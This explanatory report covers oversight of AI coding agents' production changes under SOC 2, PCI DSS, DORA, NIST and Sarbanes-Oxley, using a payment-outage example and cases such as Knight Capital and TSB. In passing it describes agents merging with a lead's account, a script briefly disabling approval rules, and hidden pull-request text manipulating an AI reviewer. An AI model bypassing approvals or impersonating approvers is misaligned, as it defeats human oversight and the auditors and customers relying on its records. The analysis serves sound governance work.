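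The payment outage also shows that a vacuum can occur without a high volume of changes. Even with one agent and a free afternoon, the engineer might have approved 40, because the diff didn't contain the missing fact. Supervising fewer agents would have given the engineer time to ask the payments team, but no particular reason to.

Their conclusion that responsibility becomes impossible to assign goes too far. They imagine an investigation in which the reviewer points to the tests, the tests lead to the agent's report that it has finished, and nobody understood the change. That may be true of the individual change. But somebody decided that one engineer could run ten agents on systems that customers depend on, and that person could have done the multiplication in advance. In the example, the engineer started the ten agents, and the team that runs the agent tools set no limit. A manager can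 ask both to justify that, even if neither could have explained the number 40. Blaming only the engineer, as the nearest human, would understate the tool team's responsibility.

Romanchuk and Bondar say a company can limit the agents' output to what people can verify, or make someone answerable for a whole batch of changes or a whole system. They say it can also let the agents act on their own authority and accept liability for the results as an organisation, but it then gives up individual responsibility for each change.

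### Sampling, ranking and testing

A common answer to the vacuum argument is that people don't need to verify every change. Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects, thinks people have already stopped reading every line because there is too much code. He recommends that they sample and audit the work, spend their time on the riskiest changes, and leave the rest to automated checks.

Sampling does little to stop an individual fault. If the engineer reviews 12 of the 30 changes at random, a faulty change has a 40 per cent chance of being reviewed. If reviewers miss 20 per cent of faults, the chance of catching it falls to 32 per cent. Reviewing all 30 changes for eight minutes each would do better, unless those hurried reviews caught fewer than 32 per cent of faults. Nobody seems to have measured what share of faults such short reviews catch.

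Random samples are more useful for judging the overall quality of the agents' work. If 2 per cent of changes are faulty, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one faulty change. A company that thoroughly reviews such a sample every week could use the results to help decide whether to run more or fewer agents, but customers would still discover some faults before the company did.

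Ranking changes by risk should work better than choosing at random, provided the ranking puts the faulty change among the engineer's 12 more than 40 per cent of the time. Osmani suggests that a configuration change needs only an automatic style check and a glance, while a change to payments needs tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns the system. The payment change in this example is both a configuration change and a change to payments. A company that ranks by the system affected would send it to the payments team, while one that ranks by size or file type would probably approve it with little review.

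Faros AI also recommends reserving human review for high-risk systems, but insists that a person or an agent review every change. Osmani has agents do a first ranking of his queue, then decides himself what to merge. This saves time, but an agent without information about the database's limit has no basis for ranking the change highly. Osmani acknowledges that models review the code in front of them and rarely catch a requirement that nobody wrote down.

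Tests have a great advantage over reviewers in that they don't tire. Romanchuk and Bondar object that adding tests can make reviews worse, because busy reviewers will look at the results and spend even less time on the code. The developers who took passing tests as evidence of correctness lend this some support, although nobody has shown that adding tests makes approvals worse overall. The objection is also much weaker against a test that blocks a specific fault. An automatic check on the total number of connections would stop the payment change even if the reviewer missed the problem. The payments team would then be answerable for keeping the check correct, which it has the knowledge to do.

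The company still needs people with time to look for faults that nobody has foreseen, so it needs some limit on the number of changes. It could cap how many unreviewed pull requests each operator can have open, so that the agents stop when the operator falls behind. With a cap of 12, the engineer in the example would begin each day with no more than four hours of review waiting.

A cap that the tools enforce would work much better than an instruction telling the agents to slow down. In under three weeks, Bashi AI wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents after they made mistakes. A technical mechanism enforced three of the corrections and partly enforced another seven. The other 35 were only text, which a later agent would see only if someone gave it the file.

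## What a SOC 2 audit asks about agent-made changes

Customers can't see whether a company follows its own rules for agents, so many business customers ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report before they sign a contract. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports. Its criteria don't require a second person to approve every change, although engineers are often told that they do. What SOC 2 requires of a company depends largely on what the company itself has promised to do.

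### What the report contains and who relies on it

An independent accounting firm examines the company's controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or detect a specified failure, and issues the report. The company describes its system, and its management states in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The auditor gives an opinion on those statements. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, gives cloud providers and payroll processors as examples of companies that need such reports and identifies their customers as the readers. In the payment example, the readers would be the shops whose card payments the company handles.

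A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The payment company could get a favourable Type 1 report by showing that its repository now requires approval for changes. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would also check whether the changes made in those months were approved. A Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and results, so a customer can read about a failed test even if the overall opinion is favourable.

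In Bovens's terms, the company is the actor and its customers are the forum it answers to. The SOC 2 report won't normally name the engineer who approved a particular change. But management has signed a statement about the controls, so executives have a reason to find out who in the company is supposed to make each one work.

### Criteria, points of focus and controls

The auditor uses the same criteria for every company. Five of those in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) apply directly to the payment change.

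| Criterion | What the company must do | Question about the payment change |
|---|---|---|
| CC8.1 | Authorise, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement changes so as to meet its objectives | Did the new limit go through these steps? |
| CC6.1 | Use security software and system design to protect its information | What keeps an agent out of the live database? |
| CC6.2 | Authorise users before giving them credentials, and remove credentials when the authorisation ends | Who authorised the agent's service account? |
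| CC6.3 | Base access on roles, responsibilities or system design, considering least privilege and separation of duties | Why could the engineer approve the work of the engineer's own agents? |
| CC1.5 | Hold individuals accountable for their internal-control responsibilities | Who has to explain that approval rule? |

CC8.1 doesn't mention pull requests or specify that a person must give the approval. In a comment letter published by the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, the AICPA calls its criteria "outcome-based". A company can choose how to meet them.

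Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", considerations to help management design controls. CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* counts almost 200 of them for the 33 criteria common to all SOC 2 subjects. The points for change management include authorising changes before development and having a process for emergency changes. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022) describes two additions, one on software patches and, for reports that cover a system's availability, one on resilience.

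According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus, and the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Ignoring a point therefore doesn't by itself cause a company to fail an audit.

The company writes its own controls. The payment company might write, "Someone other than the author approves every change before it is merged." The auditor considers whether this control is good enough for CC8.1, then tests whether the company followed it. So when an engineer hears that SOC 2 requires a second approval, the requirement often comes from a control that a colleague wrote. That colleague, or whoever now owns the control, can explain it and propose a different one. They should also avoid promising too much, because if they write that a reviewer reads every line,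 the company breaks its own rule whenever a reviewer skims.

### Testing one change

For a Type 2 report, the auditor needs a list of every change made during the period. A list of merged pull requests would leave out a change that an agent made directly to production with its operator's administrator role. A safer method is to start from the deployment tool's records and the cloud provider's log, and work back to the pull requests. The auditor can test the list by picking some changes to the live system and checking that each one appears on it.

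The auditor then draws a sample, commonly about 25 changes when the list is long, and looks for four things:

1. a request, such as a ticket, that somebody made before the work began
2. test results for the version that the company merged
3. an approval of that version from someone the control allows to give it
4. a deployment record showing that the same version went into production

The payment change would pass, even though it stopped card payments for three hours. Customer support wrote the ticket, the tests succeeded, the engineer's account approved a change by another account, and the deployment tool recorded the release. The auditor could correctly mark all four requirements as met, because the auditor is checking whether the company followed its process, not whether 40 was the right number.

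If the report covers availability, criterion A1.1 might come closer to the fault. It requires the company to monitor and evaluate its capacity, so an auditor could ask how the company makes sure its services don't exceed the database's 500 connections. The automatic check that multiplies copies by connections would be a good answer.

The evidence for each step should also come from a system that neither the operator nor the agents can alter. An auditor who relied on the record of Bashi AI's merge script would have accepted changes that had failed their tests, according to GitHub's own results.

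### What a sample can miss

If a share p of all changes lack an approval, the chance that a random sample of n changes contains none of them is approximately:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of changes are unapproved, an audit that samples 25 changes has about a 28 per cent chance (0.95^25) of finding none of them. The total number of changes hardly affects this chance, so an auditor can use the same sample size for 500 changes or 5,000. But the number of unapproved changes rises with the total.

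| Share without approval | Unapproved among 500 changes | Unapproved among 5,000 changes | Chance that a sample of 25 finds none | Chance that a sample of 60 finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 25 | 250 | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 50 | 500 | 7% | 0.2% |

If agents raise the company's output from 500 changes to 5,000 and 5 per cent still go unapproved, the number of unapproved changes rises from 25 to 250. An auditor who samples 25 changes is no more likely to find one than before. Even if all 25 were approved, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 11 per cent, which would allow more than 500 unapproved changes out of 5,000.

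Auditors know this, and their opinion on controls gives reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. They can also take a larger sample or test the riskiest changes separately. They should sample emergency changes separately too, because a general sample could easily miss a few dozen among thousands.

The platform already stores the author, approver and test results for each pull request, so a company or its auditor can often use a program to check all 5,000 instead of a sample. Manji did something similar at Bashi AI with 263 merges. This removes the sampling error, but the program may still check for the wrong thing. In 71 of those merges, the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. A random sample of 25 would have included about seven of them on average, and an auditor who compared account names would have passed every one.

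A company may give the auditor a screenshot of a repository's protection rules to show that changes require approval, but the screenshot can mislead in the same way. At Bashi AI, a script switched off the approval requirement for ten seconds while it merged a change. A screenshot from almost any other moment would have shown the rule in force. The auditor needs the log of changes to the setting for the whole audit period, but GitHub doesn't keep its audit log long enough to cover a twelve-month audit.

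### Who counts as the author

When an agent writes a change, the phrase "someone other than the author" is no longer clear enough, so the result of the audit test depends on how the company worded its control.

| Control | Would the payment change pass? |
|---|---|
| An account other than the author's approves the change | Yes, because the author is the first agent's service account |
| A person other than the author approves the change | Yes, because the engineer is a person |
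| A person who did not write, request or direct the change approves it | No, because the engineer directed the agent |
| A member of the team that owns the system approves the change | No, because nobody on the payments team saw it |

The first two controls let the engineer approve the work of their own agents. An auditor should also check whether these controls are strong enough, because a control can operate exactly as written and still be too weak for its purpose. CC6.3 requires the company to consider separation of duties, and a rule that lets one employee both order and approve a change provides little separation.

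*Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, calls separation of duties critical to ensuring that no one can approve or test their own work. If an agent's work counts as its operator's, that standard would bar the operator from approving it. It would also rule out relying only on tests that the operator's agents wrote for their own change.

The third control in the table seems the best basic wording for a company with enough staff. To test it, the auditor needs to know who directed each agent, which a pull request from a shared service account may not show. The company therefore has to record the operator's name with every change. The fourth control is stronger for the payment service, though applying it to every minor edit would add a lot of work.

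### Whether an AI approval can satisfy a control

Since CC8.1 doesn't specify who must approve a change, a company could write a control that lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes and requires a person to approve the rest. The auditor would have to decide whether that control meets the criterion.

Auditors already test automated controls. If a program blocks any merge that lacks a passing test, the auditor can try one change that should pass and one that should fail, then confirm that nobody altered the program during the audit period. One or two examples are enough because the program treats the same input the same way each time. But an AI reviewer may approve one change and reject a very similar one, and the vendor may replace the model during the audit period. An auditor would reasonably want more evidence, such as a sample of the AI's decisions, a history of its settings and model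 versions, and its results on changes where the company deliberately planted faults.

In April 2026 guidance quoted by State of AI, an online wiki, the audit firm Linford & Co says that auditors can give reasonable assurance about the controls around an AI system but not about the system's output. An AI reviewer's approval of a change is one such output. On this view, the auditor could report that the AI reviewed every change and that only administrators could alter its settings, but not that it approved the right changes. Audits of human review have a similar limit, since an auditor who finds an engineer's approval doesn't normally check the engineer's judgement either.

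Firms disagree more openly about whether the existing SOC 2 framework is adequate for AI in general. Baker Tilly thinks companies can bring AI risks into the framework. Lazarus Alliance argues that traditional SOC 2 audits often overlook those risks and leave reports incomplete, though it has an interest in saying so because it offers expanded assessments. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists development work and the operation of controls among the uses of AI that auditors need to understand, and an AI approver would involve both. None of these positions settles whether a particular AI approval is good enough, and two competent auditors could probably reach different answers about the same company.

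In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, a customer planning to remove human approvers from some changes asks whether passing an AI review can count as approval. The customer also asks how to stop Vanta's automatic test from reporting each such merge as a failure. Changing that test is easier than persuading an auditor, but it wouldn't make AI review an adequate control.

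Mirage's engineering team has gone further. *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, a Mirage post that appeared by May 2026, reports that the company's throughput of code changes, adjusted for headcount, rose 146 per cent in a year. Human review then became the remaining obstacle. A link to the post on the forum Hacker News was titled "We don't require human review on most PRs [pull requests] anymore".

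The post interprets CC8.1 as requiring an auditable process in which the company authorises, tests, approves and deploys changes in a controlled way. In practice, Mirage argues, that means human review, or at least controls proving that no single person can ship a change alone. The second option allows a company to drop human review. This reading is sensible, but an AI reviewer meets the condition only if the operator can't control it. An engineer can still ship alone if they can edit the reviewer's instructions, lower its risk threshold, merge a change it rejected, or hide text in a pull request that causes the model to approve it.

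Also, the condition mainly protects against fraud and stolen accounts. It might not have stopped the payment change, because an AI reviewer outside the engineer's control could still have lacked information about the database's limit.

A company's blog post is much weaker evidence than an auditor's opinion, and even a favourable opinion on Mirage's process would cover only Mirage's controls for a stated period. Another company couldn't use it to show that its own AI reviewer was adequate. Companies still have a reason to try AI review. With Mirage's increase of 146 per cent, 1,000 changes would become 2,460 for the same number of staff, and at 20 minutes each, review time would grow from about 333 hours to 820.

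Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, already uses agent approvals on a large scale. It used to require a person to approve every pull request in one of its largest repositories. An agent now reviews and merges 58 per cent of them without a human reviewer, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The repository includes internal tools and documentation as well as the sign-up flow, so some mistakes in it are much more serious than others. At more than 400 pull requests a week, the agent merges roughly 12,000 a year. An auditor who sampled 25 of those would see about one in 480, which is another reason to test the settings and the whole list instead of relying on a small sample.

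A company also chooses its auditor. The Journal of Accountancy notes that technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports have raised concerns about credibility. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA advises peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to identify the risks that come with higher volumes of SOC 2 audits. A customer who reads that an AI approves changes should check what the auditor tested.

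### Companies too small to separate duties

A company with one engineer can't have a second engineer approve each change. Where separating duties isn't practical, the AICPA's points of focus let management choose alternative control activities, which auditors often call compensating controls. These controls don't replace the second engineer, so the company has to work out which risk each one addresses.

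A common compensating control is to review changes after they are deployed. Once a week, a founder who doesn't write code could compare the deployments with the tickets and ask about any that don't match. If the deployment list was complete, that would expose an engineer who had secretly changed where refunds go. It wouldn't catch the connection limit mistake, because the payment change had a genuine ticket and the founder wouldn't know about the database either. The automatic check on total connections is a far better control for that mistake.

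Agents can make so many changes that reviewing them afterward becomes difficult. At 20 minutes per change, a technically trained reviewer would need 50 hours a week to check one operator's 30 changes a day. Software can match deployments to tickets and leave the reviewer with the exceptions, but the reviewer needs to control that software. If the operator's own agent prepares the list of exceptions, the only evidence about the operator's work still comes from the operator.

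A company with two or three engineers can separate some powers even when it can't separate every task. Bashi AI, for example, could have moved the power to change the approval rules from the technical lead's account to another engineer's, or alerted the other two engineers whenever someone used that power. Even the ten-second suspension of the approval requirement would have triggered an alert. For an auditor to test the alerts as a control, someone would have to investigate each one and record what they found.

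The company could also hire an outside engineer to review high-risk changes. This costs money and the outsider may not know the system well, but it gives the company a second person whom the operator's agents can't impersonate, as long as the outsider keeps their own credentials. For a small company that handles card payments, a few hours of review each week seems worth the cost.

### The AICPA's proposals in late 2026

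Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) confirms that the 2017 criteria, with points of focus from 2022, were still in force in August 2026. Both predate coding agents. On 28 October, the AICPA proposed a revision. According to Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026), the new points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decision-making.

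That list doesn't include code approval by agents, although some of its subjects are related. An AI that approves a pull request is making an automated decision, and hidden text that causes it to approve one is a form of prompt manipulation. A company could use such points of focus to improve its controls, but they aren't requirements, so adding them wouldn't by itself determine whether CC8.1 or its replacement requires a human approver.

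The AICPA is accepting comments on the revision until 15 January 2027. Umesh reports that, if the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. In November, the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description would be a natural place to tell customers that agents write or approve changes.

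Two other AICPA projects from October are less relevant to a company's own approval process. One is a practice aid on AI for audits of financial statements (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The other is a certification, offered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that reviews the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. A certificate for a vendor's agent may help a company choose a product, but the company would still have to show how it uses the agent and who can approve the agent's changes.

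For now, a company and its auditor have to agree on whether AI approval of a change is adequate, and they should do so before the Type 2 period begins. If the auditor decides in December that it never was, the company can have people review the year's changes, but those changes will still have been made without adequate prior approval.

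## What regulators expect of production changes

A company writes its own controls for a SOC 2 report, but banks, listed companies and businesses that take card payments must also follow external rules. Most of these rules were written with human staff in mind, though only some explicitly mention people. If a rule requires approval from "authorised parties" or from an independent "function", a company could argue that an AI agent qualifies. That argument is much harder to make if the rule requires two qualified individuals.

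The payment company in the example would have to meet the card industry's standard. It would also have to follow the EU's resilience rules if it held an EU licence, and US financial reporting rules if its shares traded in New York.

### Executives' signatures under Sarbanes-Oxley

Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on them.

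The act doesn't mention software changes, but companies use software to produce their financial figures. If an engineer can alter the program that adds up sales without anyone noticing, nobody can rely on the total. Auditors therefore test who can change such programs and who approved the changes, much as they do for SOC 2. The US regulator of these auditors lets them rely on an earlier test of an automated calculation only if the controls over program changes and access still work.

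Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not cover the new connection limit, because the limit affected whether payments went through, not how the company recorded them. The law would cover an agent's edit to the rule that determines which quarter a refund belongs to.

Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't specify who must approve such an edit. It requires the outside auditor to be independent of the company, but the company's own controls separate the programmer from the approver. The act is much clearer that the two executives who certify the company's reports are accountable for them. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful. Honestly relying on a control that later fails isn't a crime, but the penalties give both executives a strong reason to find out how the control works. If the company replaced human approvers with an AI on its accounting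 systems, they would also have to consider whether to disclose the switch, because they must report changes that materially affect these controls.

### Approval and separate roles for card payments

Card companies and banks impose PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, by contract on businesses that handle card data; it is not a law. Its rule for production changes, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, requires the company to document the reason for each change, its security impact and its approval by "authorized parties". The company also has to test that the change doesn't harm security and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if something fails.

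The company decides who is authorised, so an assessor might accept the engineer's click in the payment example. The assessor would be more likely to object if nobody had recorded the change's security impact. The assessor probably wouldn't raise the number 40, since the standard protects card data and the outage exposed none.

A separate rule, described in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, requires companies to separate roles between production and the environments where they build and test, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Companies with too few people to do this can use additional procedural controls instead. In the payment example, one engineer's approval was enough to send a change to customers, because the company's tools deployed whatever the engineer approved. The roles could still appear separate because the agents couldn't deploy anything themselves.

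PCI DSS requires human involvement in one place, but only when a company manually reviews its own software before release. Under requirement 6.2.3.1, someone other than the code's author must do the review, and management must approve the result. A company that uses automated review instead doesn't have to meet either condition.

### Independent functions under the EU's resilience act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. People often call it DORA, but it is unrelated to the DevOps research programme of the same name. The act makes a firm's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Board members must keep their knowledge of those risks up to date. Article 9 requires the firm to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change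 to its systems in a controlled way. Managers must approve this process but need not approve each change.

Two other articles relate closely to the fault in the payment example. Article 7 requires systems to have enough capacity for peak volumes. Article 8 requires firms to map their systems' configuration and the links between them. A supervisor could reasonably ask why the company had no record linking the payment service to the database's connection limit.

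The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains the detailed rules on approval. Article 17 requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. According to the regulation's introduction, this is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that changes are evaluated objectively. The introduction adds that changes carry risks whatever their scale, so a firm couldn't exempt the payment change on the grounds that it altered only one number.

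The payment change would almost certainly break this rule. The engineer chose the ticket, directed the agent that wrote the edit and approved the result. The agent's separate account makes no difference, because Article 17 concerns functions and the engineer performed all of them.

The required separation between the functions is less clear. Approval by the payments team would qualify if an engineer from another team had requested the change. If two members of the payments team approved each other's changes, a supervisor might see two functions or only one. Under the act's proportionality principle, firms apply its risk-management rules according to their size and risk. Some small firms follow a simplified version. Its rule on changes, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024), keeps the sequence from recording to verification but omits the rule on independence.

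Several other provisions of the delegated regulation matter when agents do the work:

- Firms must identify both people and systems uniquely, limit shared accounts, and keep users identifiable for what they do at all times. Ten agents on one service account would make this difficult.
- Firms must not give anyone a combination of access rights that could be used to get around controls. The technical lead's account at Bashi AI had such a combination.
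- Firms must assess and approve emergency changes after making them. At Bashi AI, some of the merges that broke the approval rule never got this later approval.
- The rules on developing systems also cover systems built by staff outside the technology department. Someone in customer support who uses an agent to write a small tool could therefore come under them.

These rules might not apply to Bashi AI directly, but a regulated firm with the same record would have to explain that record to its regulator. Under the regulation, firms should also set consequences for breaking their security policies.

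### Two qualified individuals under the NIST catalogue

US federal agencies must use the controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, and many companies adopt them by choice or because a government contract requires it. The basic control on changes, CM-3, lets the organisation choose who approves them. An enhancement to CM-3 uses software to block each change until the designated approvers have approved it. CM-4 requires people with the necessary skills to analyse each change's security and privacy effects before it is made.

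Dual authorisation is the strictest option. Under the guidance in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, two qualified people must approve and implement a change, and both are accountable for it. Both must be able to judge whether it correctly carries out what the organisation approved. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces a similar control for privileged commands, such as deleting a database. The guidance suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion less likely, and it warns organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response.

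"Individuals" most naturally means people. Elsewhere the catalogue refers to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes agents well. STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* also allows only qualified and authorised individuals to access systems to initiate changes. On this reading, only the engineer in the payment example counts as an individual, not the two agents, so the change still needed a second person who knew enough about the database to qualify.

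Dual authorisation is the clearest requirement for human involvement in any of these rules, but organisations can easily avoid it. NIST doesn't include it in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so each organisation decides whether to use it and on which systems. The word "individuals" also appears only in the guidance, not in the control itself.

### Knight Capital's missed server

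Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old feature, and that feature was still on the eighth server.

On 1 August, customers' orders activated a feature on a Knight server. The feature had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the feature, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

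The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that no second technician reviewed Knight Capital's installation of the new code, and that no written procedure required one to (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The SEC thought a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. It also found that Knight had no automatic way to stop trading when the firm exceeded its financial limits, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. According to the SEC, Knight did not act on 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned an error. Staff trying to fix the problem then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old feature there as well.

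The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6 per cent of what the firm had lost, and required it to hire an independent consultant. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to Courthouse News, this was the SEC's first action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since July 2011, more than a year before the loss.

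The SEC charged only the firm, Knight, and its order doesn't name the technician. Knight's chief executive had to certify every year that the firm's controls complied with the rule. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The SEC accepted that the error was unintentional and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. It still treated the defective certificate as a violation by the firm, though not by the chief executive who signed it.

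Knight's missing check also differed from the one the payment change needed, because all the information it required was on the eight servers. A program could have compared the files and reported that one server didn't match, and an agent probably could have too. A second reviewer of the payment change needed a fact that wasn't in the ticket or the diff.

The SEC also criticised how Knight had responded to earlier mistakes. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by accident. It changed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A company that responds to each agent mistake by adding one more instruction could easily repeat this error.

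### The UK senior managers regime and the TSB fine

UK regulators can go further and penalise the executive in charge. The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 to make senior people at financial firms more accountable, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles, and each person has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong, a regulator can start with that statement to establish who was in charge.

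A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. A system failure doesn't by itself prove that the manager breached this duty. The regulator has to consider what the manager knew, how serious the risk was and what a competent person in the same job would have done. Appointing capable staff and setting up a clear process help, but the manager may still have to challenge what those staff report.

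*Final Notice* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), applied this test to Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its services to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and some problems lasted for months. The immediate causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and code.

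Under his statement of responsibilities, Abarca was in charge of TSB's technology and of designing and managing the migration. He was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the technology company in the same group that built and ran the platform. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable.

Two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready and referred to confirmations from its own suppliers. Some of these were statements, with caveats, of what the suppliers expected to do. Abarca then wrote a memo recommending the move, which said that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. He covered this in one paragraph and didn't attach SABIS's letter, which wasn't in the board's papers either. The PRA found that he hadn't checked whether SABIS had critically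 assessed its suppliers' confirmations, or ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with the services that had gone live earlier.

The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 (15 per cent of his relevant income) because he settled early. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date for the move. Macfarlanes knew of no earlier fine for an individual's conduct under the regime.

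The PRA fined Abarca for his own failure to supervise, and also held the bank accountable, fining it for the wider failure to manage SABIS. TSB paid £48.65 million in total. Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) puts the FCA's share at £29.75 million and the PRA's at £18.9 million.

An executive who allows agents to change payment systems could be in a similar position. The team that runs the agent tools might report that "every change passes an independent AI review". This assurance would resemble SABIS's letter, and a reasonable executive would ask what evidence supports it. They might ask who can change the reviewing agent's settings, how many deliberately planted faults it caught, and what went wrong in the trial. They wouldn't have to read the code. In its summary of the case, the Bank of England criticises Abarca for not giving enough thought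 to further investigation before he gave the board his assurance.

This one settled case is a limited guide because no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning and the case involved a supplier, not an AI agent. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need when their firms use AI.

### What official bodies say about agents

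Singapore has addressed agents most directly. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced IMDA's guidance on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the guidance covers agents that update databases or make payments, and that it warns of automation bias. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, the guidance has four parts: organisations should assess the risks and limit agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and train its users.

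The payment company could have followed most of the framework and still had the outage. Its agents couldn't deploy code by themselves, and a person approved the change at a critical point. The framework would be more useful if it led the company to ask whether the approver knew about the database. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, calls the framework a best-practice guide, and ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

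Financial regulators have mostly fitted AI into their existing rules. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), written for Malta's financial regulator, states that the EU act requires clear governance, segregation of duties and comprehensive records. It advises firms to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI and to approve changes before they go live. This advice is sensible for introducing an AI system, but it doesn't settle whether that system may approve later changes.

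NIST has started a project to adapt its catalogue to AI. The proposed uses include single agents and multi-agent systems. The project is a good opportunity to state whether an agent can ever count as one of the two individuals in dual authorisation.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this probably doesn't cover agents that change production systems. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

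Annex III of the EU AI Act covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not ordinary software development. The closest entry is for safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that edits a payment service's settings doesn't seem to be a safety component, but one that controls fire protection in a cloud provider's data centre could be.

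If Article 26(2) applied to the payment company, the engineer would be a poor choice of overseer. The engineer had the authority to refuse the change but lacked the competence to judge its effect on the database. With ten agents to supervise, they may also have lacked the necessary support.

### Whether an agent can be the approver

Whether one of the ten agents could replace the engineer as approver depends on the rule. None of these rules mentions coding agents, so the answers in the last column are interpretations.

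| Rule | Who must approve | Required independence | Who answers | Could an agent approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not specified | Outside auditor from the company | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Possibly, if the control is reliable enough |
| PCI DSS | "Authorized parties" | Production roles from development roles, and any manual reviewer from the author | The company, under its contracts | Possibly, but not as the manual reviewer |
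| EU resilience rules | An independent function | Approving function from those that request and implement | The management body | Possibly, if the operator can't control it |
| NIST dual authorisation | Two qualified individuals | Two separate people | Both individuals | No, on the ordinary meaning |

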